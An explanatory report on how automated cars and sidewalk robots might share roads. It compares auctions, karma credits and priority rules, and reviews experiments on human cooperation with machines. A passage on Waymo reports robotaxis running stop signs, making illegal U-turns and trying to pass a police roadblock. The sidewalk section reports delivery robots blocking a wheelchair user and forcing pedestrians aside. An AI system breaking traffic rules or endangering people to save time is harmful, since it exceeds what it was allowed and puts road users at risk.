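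Neither car could gain by lying. A's bid determines only whether A wins, because the price is set by B's bid. If B bids less than 3 cents, A wants to win, and a bid of 3 is enough. Bidding more would change nothing, while bidding half a cent would lose to B's 1 cent and forfeit a gain of 2. If B bids 4 cents, A is better off losing, since winning would mean paying 4 cents for something worth 3. If winners paid their own bids instead, A would try to guess B's bid and offer slightly more, and would sometimes guess wrong.

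Truthful bids put the right car first, but they may not leave the two cars better off together. With a coin toss, A would gain 1.5 cents on average and B half a cent, for a total of 2 cents. With the auction, A gains 2 cents and B gains nothing, so the total is the same, and whoever runs the auction collects the whole gain from putting the right car first. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) found a similar problem in simulations of light traffic, where second-price auctions left cars worse off on average than first come, first served, because winners had to pay an operator.

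That paper proposes that cars pay one another directly. In its simulations, cars always did better on average this way than with second-price auctions. But if A's payment simply went to B, B would have a reason to lie, because it could bid 2.9 cents instead of 1, still lose the auction and collect 2.9. Even when an operator keeps the money, B's company might bid 2.9 just to raise a rival's costs. The argument for truthful bidding depends on companies not caring what their competitors pay.

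### Queues and repeated auctions

The argument also depends on each car bidding only for itself, but a car in a queue can't cross until those ahead of it have gone. Carlino and colleagues therefore let a waiting car add to the bids of the cars ahead. In their example, car B is at the front of its lane and bids 30 cents, and car G behind it adds 20. Their total of 50 cents beats a total of 40 from another lane. They share the price of 40 cents in proportion to their bids, so B pays 24 and G pays 16. G is then at the front and has to bid again.

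Bidding honestly is no longer always a car's best strategy here. If B had bid 21 cents, the lane's total of 41 would still have won, and B would have paid only about 20.5. If B had bid 45 cents, it would have won alone, and G could have moved up for nothing. Each car has a reason to bid less and leave more of the price to the other, but if both do so, their lane may lose. G may also waste its 16 cents if richer cars keep arriving in the other lanes and outbid it once it reaches the front.

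Repeated auctions complicate bidding further. A car that pays to cross one junction may only reach the next traffic jam sooner. A limited budget can also make truthful bidding a poor choice. Suppose a car has 3 cents to spend at two junctions, and going first is worth 3 cents at each. Its rivals bid 2.5 cents at the first junction and 1 cent at the second. If it bids truthfully at the first, it pays 2.5 cents, gains half a cent and can't afford to win the second. If it saves its money for the second, it pays 1 cent there and gains 2 cents.

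Passengers can't make such calculations at every corner, so Carlino and colleagues gave each car a software "wallet" that bids for them. The main version divides the remaining money by the number of junctions left and bids the result. With 100 cents and ten junctions ahead, it bids 10 cents. If it loses, it keeps the money and bids about 11 cents at the next junction.

The simulation covered 30,000 trips in each of four cities, with budgets spread evenly from $0 to $5. The table gives average trip times in minutes. With "equal bids", every driver counts the same, so the side with more cars waiting goes first. "System bids" are boosts that the software gives to certain cars, such as those that have waited a long time or are heading for an emptier street.

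| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 81 | 80 | 77 | 72 |
| Baton Rouge | 27 | 29 | 30 | 21 |
| Seattle | 79 | 49 | 44 | 58 |
| San Francisco | 31 | 31 | 27 | 26 |

The auction cut the average trip in Seattle by 35 minutes, but equal bids cut it by 30, so most of the gain came from counting the cars on each side rather than from finding out who would pay more. The reverse was true in San Francisco, while in Baton Rouge the auction made trips longer unless the software intervened. Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*, also suggest that auctions on city networks do well because of their randomness. Carlino and colleagues ran only three trials per city and gave all bidders the same strategy, so their results are weak evidence for or against auctions.

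### The rich go first

An auction measures urgency by willingness to pay, which also depends on wealth. A rich passenger on a shopping trip may bid 10 cents without noticing, while a poor one who is late for work bids 2 cents. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) warns that some cars may wait indefinitely because others keep outbidding them.

System bids are meant to prevent this. The software adds 1 cent to a stuck car's bid and multiplies the result by the number of seconds the car has waited, so a driver who bids nothing counts as bidding 60 cents after a minute. This limits how long poor drivers wait, but richer ones still usually go ahead of them.

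Charging for road space is also politically difficult. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that New York debated congestion charges for decades. When Manhattan's charge began in January 2025, it was $9 at peak times instead of the $15 first proposed. American toll lanes are nicknamed "Lexus lanes" even though drivers can use the free lanes next to them.

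Carlino and colleagues suggest that drivers bid with credits instead of money, with every driver given the same number each week or month. They would assign the credits to drivers rather than cars so that wealthy people couldn't get more by buying extra cars.

### Earning credits by yielding

If a junction gave priority to the cars that reported the most urgent trips, without using money or credits, every car would claim maximum urgency. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem about one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes. It shows that any rule that always rewards honesty and never misses an improvement that would hurt nobody amounts to picking someone at random and giving them what they want. Repeated decisions make other rules possible, because a car that claims urgency today can be made to give up some priority tomorrow.

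*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) uses credits called karma to decide which car goes first. Nobody can buy them. When two cars meet, each bids any number of credits up to its balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. The total number of credits stays the same, and no car may hold more than a fixed maximum.

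In the following example, each car starts with 6 credits. Going first is worth 3 points to a car in a hurry and 1 point to any other car.

| Round | In a hurry | A's bid | B's bid | Goes first | Credits afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 | A | 3, 9 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | A | 1, 11 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 4 | B | 5, 7 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 3 | B | 8, 4 |

Each car goes first twice, both times when it is in a hurry, and the two gain 12 points in total. If they had taken turns, starting with A, each would also have gone first twice, but together they would have gained only 8 points. But if A had been in a hurry again in round 3, it would have had only 1 credit left and would have lost to any bid of 2 or more.

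Credits also make reciprocity workable between private cars, even though two particular cars may not meet again for decades. A car that earns credits by yielding to one car can spend them to go ahead of another.

### How well credits work

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 self-interested cars, each making its best bid given how the others bid. The results depended on how much weight the cars gave to future encounters. Cars that gave them none spent everything whenever they were in a hurry and did badly, though better than if the order had been chosen at random. Cars that gave each encounter 85% of the weight of the one before came very close to the efficiency and fairness of a central controller that always let the more urgent car go first.

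*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) compared giving the winner's credits to the other car with sharing them among all users. Both came close to the greatest possible efficiency when users were patient. When users were impatient, sharing worked better because fewer of them ran out of credits, but it requires somebody to keep central accounts.

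People gain much less than these ideal bidders. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups to play 50 rounds of bidding against random partners. In half the groups, players were urgent half the time, with 5 points at stake instead of 1. Always letting the more urgent player win would have raised these groups' scores by about 33% over random choice, but their scores rose by only about 5% on average. In the other groups, players were urgent less often, with 9 points at stake when they were. Their scores could have risen by 50% but rose by about 9.5%.

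The gains were widely shared. Only one group did worse than random choice, by less than 1%. When the researchers ranked the players by their gains and split them into tenths, every tenth except the lowest did better than it would have done under random choice, and many players in the lowest tenth had stopped playing. The most common mistake was bidding too much when the player wasn't in a hurry. Players whose bids were within about one credit of the theoretical ideal got nearly the full benefit, which suggests that well-designed software would do better than most people.

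More recent work is mostly theoretical or about other resources. The 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues proves that, under certain conditions on how often users have urgent needs, a karma system can maximise the product of everyone's long-run gains. This measure favours equality, since gains of 2 and 2 have a larger product than gains of 3 and 1. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) proposes that charging sites keep a fixed price and hold regular karma auctions, perhaps every hour, to decide which drivers get the available capacity.

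Karma-like credits already work outside traffic. American food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and the system redistributes the spent shares among all of them at the end of each day. The food banks save some shares for times when other donations are scarce.

### Hoarding, newcomers and extra accounts

Patient users can build up credits by bidding slightly less than others, and they then get priority more often. Elokda and colleagues found a fairly small effect of this kind in their 2022 simulations. They removed it by taxing each user's balance in proportion to its square and sharing the proceeds equally among all users. The tax is half a credit on a balance of 10 credits and 2 credits on a balance of 20.

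Newcomers are harder to deal with. A car that joins with no credits has to yield to every positive bid until it has earned some. Giving each new car 9 credits would fix this, but a company could then register 100 cars it didn't need and collect 900 credits. Idle cars would also keep earning if every car received an equal share of what others spent. In the experiment, players who had stopped bidding collected credits this way until they reached the maximum. A city could link each company's share to the number of trips it provides, much as the food banks' shares depend on how many clients they serve, but someone would have to verify the trip counts.

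Robotaxis raise a further problem, because the company holds the credits but its passengers are the ones in a hurry. A company that pools credits across its fleet can yield during cheap rides and spend the credits on passengers who pay extra. Companies may still treat each other fairly over the year, but the passengers on cheap rides always wait. Passengers are then paying for priority, even though nobody has bought a credit. Keeping a separate account for each passenger would prevent this, but would also create a record of everyone's trips.

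### Which robot goes first on a walkway

On sidewalks and in hospital corridors, robots usually have to give way to people. Bern Grush, who has led work on the ISO 4448 standards for such robots, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) that this rule is inadequate. An automated wheelchair is a robot, but its passenger should have the same priority as someone in an ordinary wheelchair. A robotic guide dog must be able to hold its course to keep its user safe. A robot bringing emergency supplies to a heart patient may not have time to wait for everyone on a crowded path.

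The first two cases are fairly easy, because the robot's priority comes from a person everyone can see. A simple rule would treat any robot that carries or guides someone as part of that person. Medical cargo is harder because pedestrians can't see it, so they need some sign that the robot is carrying medicine. Sirens would make a neighbourhood unbearable, so Grush suggests special colours or symbols, or quiet chirps like those at pedestrian crossings.

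Grush also asks whether robots that meet should go in order of arrival or by the importance of their cargo. Order of arrival is probably good enough for two robots carrying lunches, since a mistake delays one customer by a few seconds. Priority classes are more useful when a delay would do much more harm to one delivery than to another. If 1 trip in 100 carries urgent medicine, and a minute's delay on such a trip does 1,000 times as much harm as on an ordinary one, the urgent trips account for about 91% of the harm when all trips are equally delayed.

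But priority classes encourage false claims. Grush asks what would stop a logistics company from programming its robots to exaggerate their priority, and how an authority could check whether a robot carries medical supplies. The hospital or pharmacy could issue a digital permit for each trip when it loads the robot. The authority could later compare the permit with the order and the delivery time, and open a few robots at random. A hospital might still mark routine laundry as urgent, so the authority should also look for senders whose share of urgent trips is unusually high.

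Audits can be rare if fines are high enough. Suppose a false claim saves a company 50 cents and auditors check 1 claim in 100. Lying doesn't pay if the fine is more than $50. If they check 1 in 1,000, the fine has to be more than $500. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim, but it may not if the company keeps poor records.

Karma would discourage exaggeration without audits, because every claim of urgency uses up credits. But it would also penalise robots that really are urgent more often than others. In one of the 2022 simulations by Elokda and colleagues, a tenth of users were urgent half the time and the rest were urgent 10% of the time. The often-urgent users won about 44% of their encounters and the others about 51%. A referee who knew everyone's urgency would have let the often-urgent users win 68%. Equal access is reasonable for commuters but wrong for a robot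 that carries medicine all day. A city could give medical robots extra credits, but it would then need audits to verify which robots were medical.

Even a truthful claim to priority can be unfair. Grush worries that companies will sell priority delivery to the wealthy while everyone else waits. A city can limit this by basing priority classes on need, so that medicine goes ahead of an expensive express lunch.

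### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Delay | Fairness | Resistance to lying | Central authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Prevents deadlock but ignores urgency | Treats everyone alike | High, though fleets may book too early | A junction computer, or none if the machines can see who arrived first |
| Second-price auction | Serves the highest bidder first | Favours the rich | High in a single auction, lower with queues and budgets | Somebody to run it and collect the money |
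| Karma credits | Near the best possible in simulations, with smaller gains among people | Gives similar access over time, even where needs differ | High if nobody can open extra accounts | A shared ledger and control over who gets an account |
| Priority classes | Save most when a few trips are far more urgent | Depends on who defines the classes | Low without audits | Somebody to define the classes and check claims |

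Cities can combine these rules. For instance, emergency vehicles and medical robots could go first, and machines of the same class could go in order of arrival. Credits are probably worth the trouble only where the same users compete thousands of times for something valuable, such as pick-up bays at a station.

For standoffs like those in Austin, a first come, first served rule would provide nearly all the possible benefit. Two companies could agree that the car that enters a narrow stretch first goes through and the other reverses. If both enter in the same second, the car with the lower registration number would go first. Each car could work this out from what it sees, at least if it had a clear view of the other end of the street.

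This rule also works when one of the cars has a human driver. Auctions and credits don't, because a driver without the right software can't bid or give credits to a robotaxi that yields. In mixed traffic, a fleet that relied on credits would have no reason to yield to most of the cars it met.

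## How people treat machines that cooperate

Most road users that a robotaxi meets in mixed traffic are people. A car that gives way loses little time if people give way to it in return, but it may lose a lot if they learn to push in front. Automation may also change how people treat one another, since a driver whose car makes some of the decisions faces different choices. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from online games that people play for small sums of money.

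### Deciding before the trip

In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each faced a social dilemma with three other players. When a player's simulated car stopped, the player could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half the players decided on the spot, and half programmed the car in advance. Over ten rounds, the players who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish they had rated themselves.

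The researchers think people cooperate more when they decide ahead of time because a small immediate comfort then matters less to them. *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, by Carne, describes the other four experiments. The second supported this explanation. In the third, people still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car during the game. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved, and in the fifth, the same effect appeared in a dilemma that didn't involve cars. Gratch told the Army Research Laboratory, in *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when somebody else acts for them.

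These experiments are good evidence that deciding in advance makes people more cooperative when the stakes are small, but weak evidence about traffic, because nobody in them drove. They also concern owners who program their own cars, whereas engineers, not passengers, program a robotaxi. Those engineers do decide in advance, but momentary comfort does not tempt them. Saving a second per trip is worth almost nothing to a driver, but across Waymo's half a million weekly trips it adds up to about 139 hours of car time.

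De Melo likewise pointed out that manufacturers and governments will share these decisions with owners. People may also be less generous when more is at stake. De Melo mentioned research in which participants wanted other people's cars to save as many lives as possible, but wanted their own car to protect its driver.

Other experiments on delegation had results similar to de Melo's. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* concerns a game in which group members risk losing their money unless the group reaches a shared target. As the title indicates, people behaved more pro-socially when artificial agents played for them. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied what is lost when people turn their intentions into a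 program for this kind of game. Software can cooperate less or more than its owner intended.

### Driving with a safety net

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes an experiment closer to real driving, in which 300 people steered small robot cars over the internet, each seeing the track through a camera on the car. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed, and a driver who crashed and failed to finish within 30 seconds earned nothing.

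In this game, known as chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns swerving. Some cars automatically braked when they got close to the other car, some automatically steered off the road at the last moment, and some did both. In half the pairs, the drivers could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!". The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers took turns.

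| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers time to work out who should go, but they still had to decide. Among pairs without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 35% to 49%. Automatic steering reduced this share to 5%, because drivers kept going and let the car swerve. Drivers with automatic steering also sent fewer messages, and often passed each other too quickly to receive them.

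Much of this is a sensible response to new incentives. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, loses 4 for swerving, and gets nothing in a crash. A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve and take 6 points. Now suppose automatic steering prevents the crash by making both cars swerve at the last second, and each driver loses only 3 points. Going straight then earns 7 points if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves, so it is always better than swerving, which earns 6. With these figures, drivers would still do better by taking turns to swerve, which averages 8 points each.

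In the experiment, automatic steering ended reciprocity, but people who had it still earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns. They also crashed less than people driving without help. However, people who received a favour were more satisfied with their partners.

Incentives alone don't explain how drivers behaved. When cars had both kinds of assistance, taking turns would have given drivers the best results, yet drivers with messages did so in only 5% of rounds. Habits also seemed to persist. In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without, and they did not give way significantly more often once it was off. However, the sample was small, and five rounds may be too few for people to adjust.

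In a follow-up with 240 people, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with virtual copies on a similar track. Without assistance or messages, drivers took turns in 15% of rounds with virtual cars and 5% with physical ones, and crashed in 19% and 11%, respectively. With messages, turn-taking was more common with the physical cars. Automatic steering eliminated it in both versions. Simulators may therefore be reliable for detecting large effects like this one, but not for estimating how often people cooperate.

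Even the physical cars were toys, and a crash cost the driver at most $1.50. Each driver also faced the same partner ten times, whereas private cars in a large city rarely meet again. The experiments show that assistance can stop two people from building up an exchange of favours, but they can't show that it would make drivers less courteous to strangers, which matters more on a public road.

### Do the two results conflict?

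In de Melo's experiments people became more considerate when a machine acted for them, and in Shirado's they became less considerate. But the machines did different jobs. De Melo's players chose what the car would do, and the car did it. Shirado's players were still driving, and automatic steering took away their main reason to give way.

The two teams also measured different behaviors. Leaving the air conditioning off helps the group whatever the others do, but taking turns requires one driver to give way first and the other to notice and return the favor. A person could easily be generous in the first situation and fail to coordinate in the second.

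So both results can be true. An experiment could test this by letting some people program in advance how early their car swerves in Shirado's game, and comparing them with people who drive. If de Melo's explanation holds for driving, the people who program their cars should give way earlier than the drivers when there is no automatic steering. With automatic steering, they would have much less reason to give way early, however far in advance they decided.

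In all of these games, the other party was a person, acting either directly or through a machine. The results therefore don't show how people treat a car that nobody in sight is controlling.

### Taking advantage of a considerate machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play economic games with either another person or an AI agent. People expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it when they stood to gain from not cooperating, and they felt less guilty about it.

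In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Taking the 100 exploits a partner who has already cooperated.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier research. Everyone played once, for real money. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The table gives the share of players who cooperated.

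| Game and role | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In the Trust game, Americans trusted an AI as readily as they trusted people, but they exploited it about two and a half times as often as they exploited people. Doing so gained them roughly 60 cents. Fear of being exploited can't explain this, because the second player already knew that the AI had cooperated.

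Japanese players treated AI and human partners much more alike than American players did. Those who exploited an AI averaged 2.5 on a guilt scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The paper describes exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is slightly stronger than the figures support. Second players there cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with people, a difference that may or may not be due to chance. There is much better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

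This counts against the idea that a machine can make people cooperative simply by cooperating. But these are abstract games without vehicles, and they leave out two consequences of cutting in front of a car on a street. The person risks a collision and usually delays somebody. In a game, it may be unclear whether any person loses when the machine does. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a review of more than 160 experiments that differ drastically in who, if anyone, receives the machine's winnings.

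Many players may have thought they were hurting no one, and a driver who blocks an empty robotaxi could think the same. Waymo's cars drove almost half their miles in California without a passenger, so there would often be no passenger to delay. The American figures may overstate the problem for occupied cars.

How much people cooperate also depends on how the machine behaves. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people tended to treat machines as outsiders, but cooperated with them as much as with humans when the machine's virtual face expressed joy after both had cooperated. In an experiment reported in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, bots that posed as people also won more cooperation, but it fell once they revealed that they were bots. A Waymo could hardly pose as a human-driven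 car, because the sensors on its roof are easy to see.

The "machine penalty" is how much less people cooperate with machines than with other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* (2026) reports that agents built on large language models close this gap when they act fairly, but not when they act selfishly or altruistically. If the result carries over to traffic, people would cooperate less with a car that always gives way than with one that gives way in its turn.

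### A car that always stops

A pedestrian and a car at a crossing are in a game of chicken, since each wants the other to wait and neither wants a collision. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball argued that automated cars would lose this game because they are so cautious that pedestrians could step out in front of them with impunity.

Pedestrians could behave very differently around cars that stop more reliably, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting, and being hit is as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in a million. If human drivers fail to stop once in 100,000 times, the average loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. The average loss falls to 1 second with an automated car that fails once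 in 10 million times, so the pedestrian steps out.

An automated car might hardly move on a busy shopping street at lunchtime. Millard-Ball thought this could put people off automated cars, but could also encourage cities to build neighbourhoods around walking.

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018), Charles Fox and colleagues modelled a car and a pedestrian approaching the same point, each repeatedly choosing whether to move faster or slower. If they can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategies for both include a small chance of a collision. Without that chance, the pedestrian would never have a reason to yield.

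Both papers are theoretical, and real pedestrians have other reasons to wait. They can't be sure that the car has detected them, and on a wide street there may be a human driver looking at a phone in the next lane. Most people also don't weigh one-in-a-million risks at the kerb. Pedestrians have evidently not stopped Waymo from running a busy service. But people learn from experience, and the incentive to step out grows as automated cars become more common and more reliable.

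Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the 2021 exploitation study, similarly warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars will create traffic jams of their own if no drivers let them join the traffic.

### How to make people wait their turn

The crudest answer is to make the cars a little dangerous. To deter the pedestrian in the example by risk alone, a company would have to let its cars fail to stop more than once in a million times. Some people would still step out because they were drunk, distracted or very young. If 10,000 people a day did so across a city, the cars would hit someone about every 100 days because the company had designed them to. That would be wrong, and no company could defend it in court.

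A smaller penalty could replace the danger. Fox and Fanta Camara have since explored whether a car could discourage people from stepping out by coming uncomfortably close to them, without aiming to hit them. A short blast of the horn would be another option. If a pedestrian dislikes the horn as much as losing 5 seconds, it would deter them from stepping out to avoid a 3-second wait for a single car, but not a 10-second wait for a stream of traffic. Mild penalties therefore work best on quiet streets, where they are least needed. They also punish people who misjudged the distance or could not walk any faster.

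Fines could also work, even if police caught few offenders, just as rare audits can deter false claims to priority. The robotaxis' cameras could supply the evidence, but a city might not want every passing taxi to report people on foot. The law may also rule out fines. Since 2023, California has barred police from stopping people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision, which is harder to prove when cars reliably stop.

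Street design can change how much pedestrians gain by stepping into the road. Fences keep people off the road but force everyone on foot to take long detours. A signal that responds within a few seconds leaves pedestrians much less to gain by stepping out, and it also gives traffic time to pass. On a shopping street, a city might instead give pedestrians priority and send through traffic elsewhere.

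That decision could be efficient. If a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by stepping out and delays one passenger by 8, the two together gain 2 seconds. If three more cars, each with one passenger, are waiting behind, the passengers lose 32 seconds in total, which is more than the pedestrian saves. "Exploiting" a cautious car is sometimes a way for pedestrians to recover time they usually lose to traffic. It becomes a serious problem when people crossing a few at a time keep holding up a long queue.

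### Waymo becomes more assertive

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco.

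A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose pedestrians arrive at a crosswalk at random, one every 6 seconds on average, and a car needs to turn across it. If the car waits for a gap of at least 12 seconds between pedestrians, its average wait is about 26 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds if it accepts a 6-second gap. Both gaps may be long enough to turn safely, but a car that waits 26 seconds will often have a queue behind it.

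Waymo's cars have reportedly done more than accept shorter gaps. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and rolling through stop signs. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. Breaking a traffic rule differs from declining to wait for an unnecessarily large gap because other road users rely on the rule to predict what the car will do.

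One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. This was unsettling and saved the car a second or two, but the car had still let him cross. Such assertiveness doesn't solve the problem Millard-Ball described, because pedestrians can still count on the car to stop if they step out. It would help more against drivers who refuse to let a hesitant car merge.

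These accounts concern real cars on real streets, which none of the experiments do, but they are anecdotes. People are more likely to tell a reporter about a pushy robotaxi than about one that waited, so the accounts show that the behaviour occurred but not how often.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% lower rate of crashes with injuries at intersections. These figures combine so much driving that they can't isolate the effect of one change in style. A useful comparison would measure hard braking by other drivers, near misses with pedestrians and queue lengths on the same streets before and after the software update. Waymo's cars already record most of this. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether assertive driving has reduced disruption, as Ludwick says, or who is worse off as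 a result.

Waymo's troubles in November 2026 don't settle the matter either. In one of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall later that month concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand, so the cars may simply have misinterpreted what was happening.

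Assertive driving also depends on the other side backing down. With the delays in the narrow-street example, holding position is the better choice only if the other car reverses at least 89% of the time. Human drivers might well reverse that often for a robotaxi, since they have somewhere to be. A rival company's cars will not if they are also programmed to be assertive, and then both cars lose five minutes. Waymo could program its cars to hold position against human drivers and reverse for a Cybercab, but if Tesla did the same for Waymos, both cars would reverse and have to start again.

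## Delivery robots and other robots on the sidewalk

One morning at the end of August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a crowd of delivery robots blocking the sidewalk. They all belonged to one company, Coco Robotics. In a statement printed in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that caused several robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station to start the day. It said the robots were moving normally again within minutes and that it had fixed the routing and added safeguards.

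The statement doesn't explain what triggered the rerouting, but identical reactions can cause a jam. For example, suppose eight robots can go around a block on the left or the right. If their shared map marks the left side as closed and each robot correctly calculates the best route for a robot on its own, all eight go right and get in one another's way. If the map then marks the right side as crowded, they may all turn back. Pigou's drivers crowded onto the narrow road for the same reason.

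If both sides were open and each robot chose by coin toss, all eight would go the same way once in 128 times, but they would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. A dispatcher could send four each way, or release one robot every 30 seconds, which at 5 miles an hour would keep them nearly 70 metres apart. Coco could direct every robot in the cluster and had no conflict of interest to settle, but someone still had to program the coordination.

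Robots also block each other. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on robot trials in four American cities, saw two of them block each other's way outside a Miami restaurant until one backed out, according to POWER Orlando's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), a story by the urban affairs magazine Next City. A rule such as first come, first served would settle most meetings between robots, but sidewalk robots mostly meet people, who follow no such rule.

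### A path without lanes

Drivers have lanes, signals and formal right-of-way rules. Pedestrians walk in both directions on either side of the sidewalk, stop to talk, and avoid one another with small, mostly unconscious movements.

In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves describe how quickly conditions on sidewalks and paths can change. An abandoned shopping trolley slowly rolled into one delivery robot. Bin bags or scaffolding can close a path that was clear the day before, and a quiet campus path fills up when classes end. Some surfaces that make streets more accessible to people also make robots slow down or brake. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) found that tactile paving, which guides blind people, repeatedly disrupted delivery robots in Seoul. A city that rebuilt its sidewalks to suit robots could therefore make them harder for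 some disabled people to use.

People on the sidewalk have not agreed to cooperate with delivery robots. A robotaxi's passenger has booked the ride, and other drivers have at least accepted the rules of the road, but a pedestrian who steps around a delivery robot is usually helping with someone else's delivery.

The lack of space matters most for disabled people. If a sidewalk has 1.4 metres of clear width and a robot takes up 0.6, someone on foot can squeeze through the remaining 0.8 metres, but a wheelchair that needs 0.9 can't. Its user can't step off the kerb either, and may have to go back to the last dropped kerb and travel along the road. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, described being stuck in the road as the lights changed because a Starship delivery robot was blocking the dropped kerb. The university paused its trial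 of the robots.

Software that considers only average delay would miss a long delay for one person. Suppose 99 people each lose 2 seconds walking around a parked robot and one wheelchair user loses 10 minutes. The average loss is about 8 seconds, but the wheelchair user bears three quarters of the total. A robot should never stop where it leaves less room than a wheelchair needs. This fixed limit would protect wheelchair users better than having the software give their delays more weight.

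### Who steps aside

For *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. They filmed for about six hours over three days in 2022 and 2023 and studied short encounters in detail.

In one encounter, a pedestrian was walking behind a robot when it slowed, drifted across the pavement and braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian had to stop mid-step and move aside, and the robot then set off again. In another, two people walking side by side saw a robot coming and moved into single file to make room for it, walking along the edge of the kerb to get past a post. Loke wanted the delivery robots to be the ones going in single file, to leave room for pedestrians.

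A person pushing a buggy had even less success. They moved close to the shop fronts to make room, but the robot kept coming toward the same side as it steered around some bin bags. The person had to stop completely, and blew out their cheeks in exasperation as the robot passed. People would normally let someone with a buggy go first.

At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked for one pedestrian, and a second pedestrian apparently thought it was letting them through. The robot then started moving toward the second pedestrian, who hurried out of the way. It had probably braked only to avoid a collision.

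The researchers conclude that people accommodate these robots more than they collaborate with them. The robots lose time by braking, but a robot that stops on a narrow pavement is still in the way, unlike a car that stops before a crossing. If the robot's software only prevents collisions, pedestrians therefore have to do most of the work of getting past.

The clips can't show how often this happens, because Reeves and colleagues chose the clearest close encounters, and most people they saw hardly reacted to the robots. They also acknowledge that neither fieldworker was disabled, which limited what they could notice.

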